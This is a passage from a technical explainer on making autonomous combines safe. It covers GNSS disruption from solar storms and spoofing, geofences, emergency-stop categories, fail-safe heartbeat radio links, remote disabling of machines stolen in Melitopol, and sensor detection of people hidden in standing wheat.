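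Satellite positioning depends on the precise timing of radio signals, which charged particles from a solar storm can disrupt, according to a product manager in John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*. RTK normally cancels most atmospheric error because the reference station and the tractor receive signals through almost the same air. When atmospheric conditions vary sharply over a short distance, a correction that is right for the station can be wrong for the tractor. Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers* reported that a dealer with 20 stores in Nebraska and Kansas told its customers to turn RTK off and use another correction service.

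Some farmers stopped work. In 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, a Nebraska farmer described tractors shut down at the ends of the fields. Stopping was expensive, but it was the right outcome for keeping the machines within the field boundary.

A machine that keeps going with a wrong position is more dangerous. A Kentucky farmer told Newman that he was spraying a field with a driveway through it when his guidance drifted more than 30 feet (9 m). By the next morning it was more than 60 feet (18 m) off. He could see the driveway and knew something was wrong. An unmanned sprayer relying on the same position would have treated ground beyond its boundary as part of the field.

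Shawn Dahl of the US Space Weather Prediction Center said in FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops* that the disturbed atmosphere was still disrupting some signals at certain times of day a night or two after the storm. A farmer who restarts an unmanned machine as soon as a storm ends may therefore be doing so too early.

In *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, Klaudt (2025) gave an assumed loss of $565 million for Midwestern crop producers. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) assessed such losses by first estimating how much production a representative farm loses when it plants late. The $565 million figure measures delay and is a poor guide to danger, since most tractors had someone aboard to notice the GNSS error.

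Griffin expects growers to see more storms like this one. *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* reports that weaker storms can also disrupt guidance, and quotes a farmer whose automatic steering jolted left or right and then needed a manual reset. A jolt is a particular problem beside a boundary because the machine may have used up much of its margin before it begins to stop.

### Jamming, spoofing and a separate check

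People can also cause positioning failures. Jamming drowns out the faint satellite signals with radio noise. Spoofing replaces them with fake signals, so the receiver calculates a false position.

A jammed receiver usually loses its position, and a machine can be designed to stop when that happens. Spoofing is harder to deal with because the false position may look normal. If the false position is 20 m inside the field while the combine is at the edge, the geofence check will still pass. The machine can compare the satellite position with its wheel speed and measured turns, which would expose a sudden jump, but a slow drift would be harder to catch.

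A boundary check that uses no satellites would help with both. *Autonomous Agricultural System and Method for Operating the Agricultural System* (European Patent Office, 2020) describes one. The farmer places a radio station in the centre of the permitted area and adjusts its range. The machine switches off if it loses contact with the station.

The idea is attractive because a bad map or false satellite position cannot keep the machine running once it is out of range. Its weakness is that the signal covers a circle, and fields are seldom round. In a square field with sides of 200 m, the signal has to reach 141 m from the centre to cover the corners, so it also reaches 41 m past the middle of each side. Hills and buildings would distort that circle. The station could stop a combine from driving away across the countryside, but probably not from crossing the road beside the field. The patent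 gives no evidence of how reliably the invention works.

### Evidence for each component

A geofence relies on a chain of components, from the receiver to the brakes. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows how engineers can gather safety evidence for such a chain. The method could apply to combines, although the paper's numbers do not, because the team worked indoors with small factory robots.

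Ultra-wideband positioning uses very short radio pulses. A tag on the robot sent pulses to four fixed receivers, and software calculated the robot's position from the differences in arrival time. A laptop compared this position with a danger zone and sent the stop command over Wi-Fi. The supplier claimed an error of less than 30 cm for 98 per cent of positions, so the team placed a virtual stop line 30 cm before the danger zone.

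Two robots drove towards the zone in nine configurations, 50 times in each. The robot stopped outside the zone every time in only two configurations. In both, it moved at about 9 cm/s, the tag transmitted every tenth of a second, and no other demanding program was running on the robot. At about 28 cm/s, the robot entered the zone in every configuration tested. At the lower speed, running a data server on the robot's small computer caused failures, and so did halving the transmission rate.

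The margin formula suggests why speed mattered so much. At 28 cm/s, a robot crosses a 30 cm buffer in 1.1 seconds, so a delay of that length uses all of it. At 9 cm/s, crossing it takes more than three seconds.

The team proposed writing a "safety contract" for each component, specifying a property the component will provide, with what confidence, and under what conditions. For the robots, the property was stopping no more than 30 cm past the virtual line. The conditions included a speed limit and priority for the control program on the robot's processor. The team also asked for a gap of "at least" 100 milliseconds between tag transmissions, but they presumably meant at most, since the robots did worse at 200.

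For a combine, one contract might state that if the latest RTK correction is less than ten seconds old, the receiver will give a position accurate to within 5 cm. Another would cover how quickly the brakes respond to a stop signal. The maker could then replace the receiver without retesting the whole combine, provided the new receiver met the same contract.

Confidence in each contract has to be high because the components form a chain. If five components each met their contracts 99 per cent of the time and failed independently, all five would meet them only about 95 per cent of the time. Many test runs are also needed, because fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Hodge and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and calculated that each configuration would need 16,369 runs to support a true guarantee.

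The receiver's contract must cover more than average accuracy. Aviation engineers also require integrity, a measure of how far a user can trust a positioning system to warn them when its error becomes too large. A receiver with this kind of monitoring continuously calculates a protection level, a distance that its true error should almost never exceed. If a combine's margin allows half a metre for position error, the combine should stop when the protection level exceeds that, even if the actual error is only 2 cm.

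This would sometimes stop the machine unnecessarily, so farmers might dislike it, but the combine would not have to keep a 9 m allowance every ordinary day to guard against a rare storm. The hard part is calculating a trustworthy protection level during the storm, when the usual assumptions about the atmosphere are least reliable.

### A pond, a power line, a footpath and a child

The surveyor has to map a pond in the middle of the field separately, as an area excluded from the operating zone. If the surveyor forgets, the combine's sensors may not detect the pond. The draft of ISO 18497-3 lists bodies of water and holes among the things that sensors can miss. A pond also changes size. Where the bank rises one metre in 20, a 30 cm rise in the water moves its edge 6 m outwards, twice the distance that the combine needs to stop from 2 m/s. The map should therefore show the pond at its highest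 level, and a geofence will then work well.

An overhead power line is hard to show on a flat map because the map has no heights. A combine may pass safely beneath the line with its unloading pipe folded but touch it with the pipe raised. The farmer could exclude the strip beneath the line, or the software could prevent the pipe from rising there. Both work only if someone has recorded the line, because sensors have trouble detecting a thin wire. Stopping after contact would not make the combine safe, because anyone who walked up to it could be electrocuted.

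A public footpath across the field can divide it into two operating zones, with a person driving the combine from one to the other. If the path is 2 m wide and the combine stays 3 m away on each side, the excluded strip is 8 m wide. It would take up 4 per cent of the square four-hectare field, and the farmer could cut the crop there by driving the combine manually while someone watched the path. This protects walkers who stay on the path, but not those who leave it, for example to follow a dog into the wheat.

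Suppose a child is hiding in the crop, 50 m inside the boundary. The map is correct, the receiver is accurate to a centimetre and the brakes work perfectly. The combine can still run over the child, because its whole path is inside the area where the geofence allows it to be. A larger margin or better positioning would not prevent this.

A geofence keeps the machine inside the field, which protects people on the road and in the neighbour's garden. It can also keep the machine away from fixed dangers that someone has mapped, but it cannot stop people from entering the field. Similarly, when robotaxi companies use geofences to keep their cars away from an emergency scene, the geofences restrict only the cars. Keeping people out of a field takes a real fence, a locked gate or someone watching the entrance. If a child gets past all of these, the machine has to detect the child or the supervisor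 has to stop the machine.

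## The kill switch

A supervisor who sees a child in the wheat must be able to stop the combine at once. On a farm, "kill switch" can mean any of four different devices.

An emergency-stop button on the machine halts it when pressed. AgXeed puts several around the body of its driverless tractors. They mainly help a person who is already beside the machine, such as a worker who sees a combine's reel catch a colleague's sleeve. They are little use to someone at the edge of the field. A supervisor 200 m away, running at 5 m/s, would take 40 seconds to reach where the combine had been, and by then it could be 80 m further on.

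A wireless stop puts the button on a transmitter that the supervisor carries, so they don't have to run to the machine. An automatic stop, or protective stop, happens without any action by the supervisor, for instance when a sensor fails or the machine reaches its geofence. Remote disabling is a command that a maker or dealer sends over a network, usually to prevent a stolen machine from starting. Nobody should rely on it to protect people in the field.

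### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The descriptions below follow Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. The last column applies the emergency-stop rules in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850.

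| Category | What the controls do | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | Yes |
| 1 | Use the power to bring the parts to rest, then cut it | Yes |
| 2 | Bring the parts to rest and leave the power on | No |

The category numbers do not rank stops by speed or safety. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains that after a category 0 stop, a motor coasts until it runs down or something mechanical stops it. Similarly, a driver who switches off the engine and lets the car roll will travel much further than one who brakes. ISO therefore leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment of each machine. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for any shutdown in a dangerous situation. That makes sense because the parts still have power, so a fault or stray command could set them moving again.

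AgXeed calls the two kinds of stop its tractors make hard and soft. In a hard stop, which resembles category 0, the engine stalls and the parking brakes engage because someone has pressed an emergency button or something has touched the bumper. The tractor's laser sensor is meant to make hard stops rarer by detecting objects further off. When it detects one, the tractor makes a soft stop, slowing down and eventually stopping with its engine running, which resembles category 2. If the object moves away within several seconds, the tractor resumes automatically. Otherwise, it puts on the parking brake and prompts the farmer, who may be somewhere else, to decide whether it should continue.

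A soft stop is reasonable when a deer crosses the tractor's path, but it is less reassuring when the object is a person who then steps out of the sensor's view to look at the machine, because the tractor could restart while they are beside it.

### What keeps moving after the engine stops

A combine is harder to stop than a tractor because so many of its parts move. Cutting the engine's power may halt the crawlers quickly, especially if they have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power is cut, but the threshing drum, a heavy cylinder that beats the grain out of the ears, keeps spinning.

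Suppose 150 kg of the drum's mass lies 0.3 m from its axis and the drum turns 800 times a minute, or about 84 radians a second. Its energy is:

½ × mass × radius² × (angular speed)² ≈ 47 kJ

At 2 m/s with an empty tank, the Kubota combine has about 11 kJ of energy from its forward motion. The drum in this example would hold about four times as much. If friction and air resistance removed an average of 1 kW, the drum would turn for about 47 seconds after the engine stopped. A brake that removed 10 kW would stop it in about five seconds. The drum's dimensions and these losses are assumptions, but any heavy drum at working speed will keep turning for some time after the engine stops.

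If the header is still coupled to the drum, the drum's energy can also keep the knife and reel moving. A category 0 stop could therefore leave the combine standing still with its most dangerous parts in motion, just as somebody runs up to help. A category 1 stop would suit these parts better, because the controls would disconnect the header and brake the drum before cutting the power. The controls would have to keep working for several seconds, so a sensible design would include a separate timer that cuts the power even if they fail.

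A raised header also stores energy, and it can drop if it loses the hydraulic pressure holding it up. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part fall when the power fails, so the combine needs a valve that holds the header in place without power. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*.

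ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to halt dangerous movements without creating new hazards. The stop must also leave other protective functions working, including fire suppression and the release of trapped people. On a combine, that could mean keeping enough power to turn the reel backwards and free someone's arm.

The standard also requires a design that lets a person press the button without first thinking about the consequences. A supervisor who has to wonder about them will press the button too late. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance, for example, whether a combine with a full tank might tip if it stops abruptly on a slope.

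Designers must also decide how much one button should stop. ISO 13850 normally requires it to stop the whole machine, but a button can also cover a group of machines. If a driverless tractor is pulling a grain cart beside the combine and the supervisor stops only the combine, the tractor might still run over the person who caused the alarm. When machines work together, the EU's regulation requires their stop controls to stop all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running, so one button should probably stop both the combine and the tractor. If they have separate buttons, the supervisor must be able to tell which button stops which machine.

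### Why the button is only a backup

ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids makers to use it as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), already described the emergency stop as a backup, for instance if something else fails. The EU's regulation has a similar rule.

A kill switch can't replace a guard that works without anyone's attention, because the switch does nothing until somebody notices the danger. Suppose the combine's cameras detect nine out of ten people who get in its way, and the supervisor also notices nine out of ten. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one person in a hundred. A maker who left out the cameras because the supervisor had a kill switch would raise that to one in ten. Real misses overlap, since tall wheat can hide a person from both, so together they would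 miss more than one in a hundred.

An engineer can put a cage around a factory press but not around a combine's header. Even so, the EU's regulation requires more than a supervisor with a stop button. An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

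The emergency stop is also the wrong protection for someone who has to reach into the header. Under ISO 13850, it does not count as a way of preventing an unexpected start. A worker clearing straw from the knife should shut down the engine and take the key, even if the emergency stop is already pressed.

Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start anything. With a driver in the cab, this mostly protects against carelessness. It matters more on an unmanned machine because the person who restarts it may be far away. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) lists restarting a machine remotely without an adequate view of the situation, and walking up to check a machine that has failed, among the risks that farmers should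 consider. The danger is greatest when one person restarts the combine while another is inspecting it.

### A radio link that fails safely

A simple wireless stop would send a command only when the supervisor pressed the button. If the transmitter's battery were flat or a hill blocked the signal, the command would not arrive and the combine would carry on. The supervisor might discover the fault only in an emergency.

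In a safer design, the transmitter repeats a "keep running" message, called a heartbeat, perhaps ten times a second. The machine restarts a timer each time it receives one, and stops if the timer runs out. Pressing the button sends a stop command and also ends the heartbeat, so the machine stops even if the command gets lost. It also stops if the transmitter's battery goes flat, an aerial breaks or the supervisor drives out of range with the transmitter. The radio station in the European patent described earlier uses the same principle to keep a machine within range.

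The EU's regulation requires this kind of protection on machines that a driver steers by remote control. They must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This requirement does not apply to an unmanned combine, because its supervisor does not steer it, but the combine must still meet the more general rule that a failure of a wireless connection must not create a hazard.

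For autonomous machines, the regulation limits a remote supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it or moving it to a safe position. It permits these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting, but read literally, it would also prohibit a remote stop when the supervisor's camera feed fails, although ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times. The simplest solution is for the machine to stop by itself when the supervisor loses the view. This fits the regulation, which does not allow the machine to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

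It is unclear how long an interruption the regulation would allow. AgXeed lets a farmer stop the tractor's engine over the internet, but the tractor keeps working for 20 minutes without a connection, and at 2 m/s it could travel 2.4 km in that time. Its sensors and emergency buttons would still protect people nearby, but the farmer could not rely on a phone to stop it. A phone is adequate for routine pauses, but a supervisor responsible for people's safety needs a dedicated transmitter with a heartbeat signal.

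### False stops and late stops

Radio messages sometimes get lost even when nothing is wrong, so the designer has to decide how many the machine can miss before it stops. A higher limit keeps these losses from halting the harvest every few minutes, but it also lets the machine run longer after the link has failed.

The table assumes ten messages a second, a 1 per cent chance of losing each one, and a season of 300 hours. The distances are how far the machine travels between receiving its last message and starting to stop.

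| Messages missed in a row before stopping | False stops in a season | Distance at 2 m/s | Distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100,000 | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | About 1,100 | 0.4 m | 1.1 m |
| 3 | About 11 | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |
| 5 | About one every 900 seasons | 1.0 m | 2.8 m |
| 20 | Effectively none | 4.0 m | 11.1 m |

On these figures, five is a good choice. At 2 m/s, the machine travels at most an extra metre, and only if the link fails just as the supervisor presses the button. If the link is working, the machine receives the stop command without waiting for the timer.

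Real radio links lose messages in bursts. If the combine drives through a hollow that blocks the signal for two seconds, it will miss about 20 messages in a row. If it is set to stop after five missed messages, it will stop in that hollow on every pass. Raising the limit above 20 would avoid this, but a combine whose link had really failed would then travel more than 4 m before it began to stop. Moving the supervisor or adding a relay station would be better than raising the limit.

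False stops also reduce safety. Each one may send someone into the field to find the cause, and a farmer who has made several such trips in an afternoon will be tempted to bypass the device. Under Grain Producers Australia's code, operators are not to tamper with the safety of a machine that its maker still supports. That rule will be easier to follow if false stops are rare.

The supervisor can also press the button by accident. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, the law that the new regulation replaces, suggests several ways to prevent accidental use of controls. One is to require two actions, but that would break ISO 13850's rule that one action must trigger an emergency stop. A recess or a raised collar around the button is better. The button must also be strong, because people hit emergency stops hard.

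### Keeping the stop separate from the driving software

The stop command has to reach a device that will still act on it. If it goes to the same computer that steers the combine, a software crash could leave the machine driving and unable to stop. The risk is software failure, not that the combine would resist being switched off, as some AI agents might. In the indoor trials by Hodge and colleagues, running one extra program on a robot's small computer was enough to make the robot enter the danger zone.

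An independent stop has its own receiver and its own circuit, which can disconnect the drive and apply the brakes whatever the steering computer is doing. The driving software can request a stop through this circuit but cannot cancel one. The EU's regulation requires an autonomous machine's control system to carry out its safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving orders.

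The Commission's guide also describes redundancy, which means duplicating parts so that one fault does not disable the safety function. If each of two stop circuits failed once in 1,000 attempts and their failures were unrelated, both would fail once in a million attempts. If 5 per cent of the failures had a shared cause, such as a single battery powering both circuits, the combined rate would rise to about one in 20,000. The guide therefore suggests building the duplicate parts with different technologies and monitoring them automatically so that a fault is detected before anyone needs the stop.

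A heartbeat checks the radio link ten times a second, but it can't detect a seized brake. Only a real stop tests the whole chain. AgXeed's tractors check during start-up that all their emergency stops are working, and the Australian code calls for regular tests of the safety stop as part of emergency drills. If a farmer tested the stop only once, at the start of a 30-day harvest, a fault that developed at a random time would go unnoticed for 15 days on average. Testing every morning would reduce that to half a day.

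### Five conditions for a working stop

When a supervisor uses a kill switch to protect somebody, five things have to go right:

1. The supervisor notices the danger.
2. The supervisor presses the button in time.
3. The command reaches the machine.
4. The machine obeys it.
5. The machine is safe once it has stopped.

The heartbeat deals with the third condition and an independent stop circuit with the fourth. Engineering can do much less about the first two.

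Suppose a person stands up in the wheat 5 m ahead of the knife while the combine is moving at 2 m/s. With the delay and braking assumed for the field boundary, the combine needs 3 m to stop after the supervisor presses the stop button. It covers the remaining 2 m in one second, so the supervisor has only that long to see the person, understand what is happening and press the button.

If the supervisor reacts a quarter of a second too late, the header hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. If the supervisor is half a second late, the brakes take hold only as the header reaches the person, still moving at 2 m/s. A supervisor who is looking the right way with a thumb on the button might stop the machine in time, but one who is reading a text message will not.

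At 1 m/s, the combine would need only 1.25 m to stop, and the supervisor would have 3.75 seconds to press the button, nearly four times as long. At 20 km/h, it would need about 13 m, so it would hit the person even if the supervisor pressed the button instantly.

The button is much more useful against dangers that develop slowly. If the supervisor sees a walker 40 m ahead of a combine moving at 2 m/s, the supervisor has more than 18 seconds to press it. There may be a similar amount of time if the combine starts to drift off its line or smoke rises from the engine. Only automatic detection or keeping people out can protect a person who would otherwise appear a few metres ahead.

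The fifth condition is easy to overlook because a stationary machine looks safe. Grain Producers Australia's code defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk to an operator or bystander, even when the control system fails or partly fails. A combine standing in the middle of its field with the knife and drum at rest usually meets that definition, unless it is on fire or touching a power line. A combine stopped on a farm track at night doesn't meet it, because a car may run into it. The code asks farms to include fire in their emergency plans. If the combine has stopped with a crawler track on somebody's leg, rescuers need a way to move it.

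### Protecting the switch from sabotage

Anyone who can operate a remote stop can use it to disrupt the harvest. Grain Producers Australia's code lists hacked, lost, delayed and misdirected communications among the risks to consider.

Jamming a simple stop link would prevent the supervisor from stopping the combine, whereas jamming a heartbeat link would stop it, which is annoying and possibly expensive but usually harmless to people nearby. Imitating the heartbeat is more dangerous. Someone could record the "keep running" messages and replay them after the supervisor had pressed the button. The machine should therefore accept only messages with a valid cryptographic code and a number that increases each time, so that it can reject replayed ones. The EU's regulation requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units.

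Stopping a machine should still be easier than starting it. Anyone can press the red button on the side of a combine without a password, including a passing vandal. That risk is acceptable because a refused stop could kill someone, while an unnecessary one wastes only a few minutes. The balance of risks is different when one command can reach thousands of machines. An attacker who took over a manufacturer's server in harvest week could prevent a whole region from cutting its wheat, and the ability to disable all those combines at once would do almost nothing to protect people in the fields.

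### The machines taken from Melitopol

The best-known case of remote disabling comes from the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. They started with two combines, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went to a nearby village. Others went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite positioning located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to start the combines, they found them remotely locked.

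Most of these details come from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The central claim has some support from the German broadcaster DW. It reported that the dealer had described the thefts on Facebook and that Väderstad, a Swedish maker whose equipment was also stolen, had said the machines had been "remotely locked". It is unclear whether this included the Deere combines.

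It is also uncertain whether the maker or the dealer sent the command. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, credited the dealership and cited CNN, but CNN's contact did not identify anyone. The case still shows that someone could lock a combine from a great distance.

The case also does not show that anyone could have stopped a combine at work. The reports describe machines that would not start, and preventing a start is much easier to do safely than stopping a moving machine of several tonnes from another country. The lock may not have been permanent either. CNN's contact said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that the thieves could still sell the combines for parts.

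### The dispute over the maker's power

Many people welcomed the idea that thieves could not start the combines they had stolen. But a maker's ability to disable a machine is less welcome to a farmer who has paid for it. DW reported the worry that makers could disable vehicles "for any reason". A farmer might fear losing the use of a combine during a dispute over a repair bill.

This worry is part of a wider argument about repair. At the time of DW's report, John Deere's licence did not allow owners or independent mechanics to modify the software on its machines, and the company faced several lawsuits accusing it of monopolising repairs. Some American farmers had used pirated Ukrainian versions of the software to get around the restrictions.

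DW reported that software makers generally say they need the restrictions to protect their systems from hackers and keep users' data safe. Theft is another argument for the lock itself. Insurers recommend satellite tracking, and many manufacturers now supply software that can disable a stolen vehicle.

The security argument has some merit for autonomous machines. A farmer who installs pirated software on a driverless combine may unknowingly damage the stop function, which could endanger other people, such as a neighbour's child. But the argument is only about who may change the software. It leaves open who may disable a working machine, for what reasons, and how the owner can appeal. A maker could keep the safety software closed and still promise to lock a machine only at the owner's request or under a court order.

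If makers could not disable combines remotely at all, the machines would be easier to steal but not necessarily more dangerous. The supervisor's transmitter can signal the combine directly, so the stop command that protects people in the wheat does not have to pass through the maker's servers.

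## Detecting people in the field and supervising the machine

A geofence cannot protect a child who is already in the wheat. Stopping the combine can, but if it is unmanned, its sensors or its supervisor must first detect the danger. The sensors monitor continuously but have difficulty detecting people through wheat. A supervisor can recognise other signs of danger, such as a worried parent calling across the field, but may be distracted.

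### What ISO 18497-2 requires

An obstacle protection system consists of sensors that detect people and objects and controls that slow or stop the machine in response. ISO 18497-2 sets out design principles for these systems. They apply if the maker's risk assessment finds that hitting a person or object is a significant hazard and the maker relies on such a system to reduce the risk. Both conditions will nearly always hold for an unmanned combine. The principles cover detection, operating limits, monitoring, faults and what the maker must tell the farmer.

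The wording became stricter as the standard developed. A 2022 draft called for makers to consider the principles, while ISO's final draft required them to design the machine's automated functions according to the principles. The published clauses on detection and operating limits cover "perception and supervisory systems" together, which suggests that a maker may divide the job of detecting people between sensors and a human supervisor.

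The standard is much less specific about how good the detection has to be. As in the first part, ISO leaves the details to standards for particular machines or to the maker's own risk assessment. An annex on detection performance is about a page long. It is only advisory, as are the annexes on sensor types and on the warning and hazard zones around a machine. So a farmer who knows that a combine follows ISO 18497-2 still doesn't know how often it would miss a person crouching in wheat.

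Manufacturers have noticed this gap. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes an early 2024 workshop held by the German machinery makers' association VDMA, where participants concluded that the specifications in ISO 18497 were insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines safely to market. The new edition appeared a few months later, but the criticism probably still applies because that edition also leaves out detailed tests. VDMA set up a working group to write guidelines for testing how well sensors detect people. Its tasks include defining suitable test objects and testing complete systems, including the software, rather than the sensor alone.

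### How far ahead a machine has to see

With the one-second delay and the braking assumed for the field boundary, a combine moving at 2 m/s travels 3 m between detecting a person and stopping. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 3 m in the two seconds the combine takes to stop. The sensors therefore have to detect the person at least 6 m ahead of the knife. At 20 km/h, the distance is about 19 m.

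The software may also wait for several images in a row to show a person, so that a flicker of light doesn't stop the harvest. At ten images a second, waiting for five adds half a second. With the combine moving at 2 m/s, the gap between it and the approaching walker would shrink by 1.75 m in that time.

The sensors must also cover the sides of the machine. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) concerns a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. In an earlier hazard analysis, the riskiest situation was a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moved from one row to the next. A combine turning at the end of a field poses a similar problem because its header swings across ground that a forward-facing camera may not cover.

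### Why standing wheat is difficult

Wheat can hide a person from a camera, and how much it hides depends on the angle. The length of crop that the line of sight passes through is:

wheat in the way = distance × (crop height − person's height) ÷ (camera height − person's height)

Here the person's height means the height of their highest point, which is lower if they are crouching or lying down. The table assumes wheat 60 cm tall, with 500 randomly placed stems per square metre, each 3.5 mm thick. It also assumes a camera 3 m above the ground and 3 m behind the knife.

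| Person | 3 m ahead of the knife | 13 m ahead of the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching, 50 cm high | 0.2 m of wheat, about 66% of sight lines clear | 0.6 m of wheat, about 33% clear |
| Lying down, 25 cm high | 0.8 m of wheat, about 26% clear | 2.0 m of wheat, about 3% clear |

A combine could stop within these distances for a person who stays still, at 2 m/s and 20 km/h respectively. Leaves and ears would block more of the view, and the rest of the body is deeper in the crop than its highest point. At 20 km/h, the combine would have to recognise a person lying down from about 3 per cent of their outline. Slowing down helps because the combine needs less distance to stop and the camera sees the person from a steeper angle.

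A higher camera helps for the same reason. In several European countries, people fly drones with thermal cameras over meadows early in the morning to find fawns before mowing. A farmer could check a wheat field the same way, but somebody might still walk in after the drone lands.

The opposite problem is that the crop itself can look like an obstacle. Happich and colleagues point out that tillage machines usually work where there is little or no vegetation, which makes harvesting a fundamentally different problem. Kubota's engineers had this problem with their tractor sensors. Each type of sensor has its own difficulties:

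| Sensor | What it measures | Difficulty in ripe wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Dust, darkness, a low sun and clothes the colour of straw |
| Lidar | Distance, from reflected laser light | Dust and wheat ears also reflect the beam |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | The crop reflects too, and a still person may not stand out |
| Thermal camera | Heat | On a hot afternoon, the ground can be as warm as a person |
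| Ultrasonic sensor | Distance, from reflected sound | Short range, and stems reflect sound |

The 2022 draft of ISO 18497-2 acknowledged that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and ISO suggested combining types that complement each other. How the software combines their signals affects both detection and false stops. If two sensors each detect 95 per cent of people and their misses are unrelated, letting either one stop the machine raises detection to 99.75 per cent, but every false alarm from either sensor also stops it. Requiring both to agree causes far fewer false stops, but detection drops to about 90 per cent. In practice, misses overlap, so letting either sensor stop the machine would detect less than 99.75 per cent of people.

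Another approach is to look for anything that doesn't resemble the crop. *Obstacle Detection System for Agricultural Mobile Robot Application Using RGB-D Cameras* describes a field robot by Ball and colleagues that images the 10 m ahead of it and compares each image with recent ones. This works because rows of crop or stubble are straight and parallel, so the software can remove most of them from the picture. It doesn't need training on every posture a person might adopt. A range of 10 m would be enough for a combine at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h), though not at 20 km/h. The method is also likely to react to a patch of wheat flattened by a storm, which is harmless but looks different from the recent images.

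Weather adds to these difficulties. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* recommends telling users how much rain a safety sensor can tolerate. Farmers seldom run combines in the rain because wet grain is hard to store, but a farmer hurrying to finish before a storm needs to know how much rain makes the sensors unreliable.

### Trials with dummies, barrels and people

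The most systematic tests use a dummy and run all year. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, describe an outdoor test stand on a farm, where a rig moves a child-sized dummy towards a sensor from different directions at up to 2.3 m/s. Every six milliseconds, a computer records the dummy's position and whether the sensor reports a detection. At full speed, the dummy moves about 1.4 cm between records.

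The resulting map shows where the sensor detects the dummy, and the researchers compare it with the area the sensor is supposed to cover. Gaps inside that area show where the sensor could miss a person, and detections outside it could cause false stops. The stand runs a scheduled test every three hours, day and night, or 2,920 times a year, and runs extra tests when rain or fog arrives. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems, including lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and several kinds of camera.

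Running the stand outdoors is an advantage because a climate chamber can produce fog or rain but not the combinations of conditions that occur on a farm. The paper mainly demonstrates the method, using one flat-scanning lidar as its example. The first application was a driverless feed mixer, whose maker helped fund the project after failing to find a suitable sensor on the market. A feed mixer works at low speed around farm buildings, so a sensor that does well on this stand could still fail in a wheat field.

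*Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes another test track, which does run through a crop. Krause and colleagues moved sensors on rails through sections of a real field, past targets fixed in known positions, and could repeat the same scene as the plants grew and the seasons changed. But a fixed track covers only one place, and it can't reproduce how a tractor and its implement block part of a sensor's view. Krause and colleagues conclude that such a track can't replace trials with a real machine.

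Recordings from a moving tractor come closer to that. *FieldSAFE* contains about two hours of data from grass mowing in Denmark in October 2016, with people, mannequins, barrels and rocks in the field. The tractor carried ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar and radar, while a drone overhead recorded where every obstacle was. Other researchers can run their own detection software on the recordings and compare the results. But two hours is so short that a detector that caused a false stop every three hours on average would have about an even chance of causing none during the whole recording.

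The choice of test object can also make a bad detector look good. A draft of the first ISO 18497 used a barrel-shaped object to stand in for a person. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016), in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, deliberately trained a neural network to detect that barrel. Its barrel detections were correct 99.9 per cent of the time in row crops and 90.8 per cent of the time in grass mowing, though these figures don't count any barrels it missed. The network did not detect people, so a machine using it could pass the barrel test and still run somebody over.

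A dummy that looks like a child is harder to cheat with, but a detector could still learn to recognise one dummy. Testers therefore need a variety of dummies and postures, which greatly increases the number of runs. They need 299 runs without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of people in one set of conditions, and 2,995 to show that it detects at least 99.9 per cent. They would have to repeat this for a person lying down, for dust and for a low sun, because a good average could hide a serious weakness in any one of these conditions.

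*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) includes a method for detecting people in orchards by using lidar to find the reflective strips on high-visibility clothing. This could work well for farm workers, but not for a trespasser or a child, who won't be wearing reflective strips. The project also considered having the robot log every pedestrian it detected, to check the risk assessment's assumptions about how often people and robots would meet. Combine makers could do the same at little cost, and the logs would supply some of the historical data that risk assessments for farm machines currently lack.

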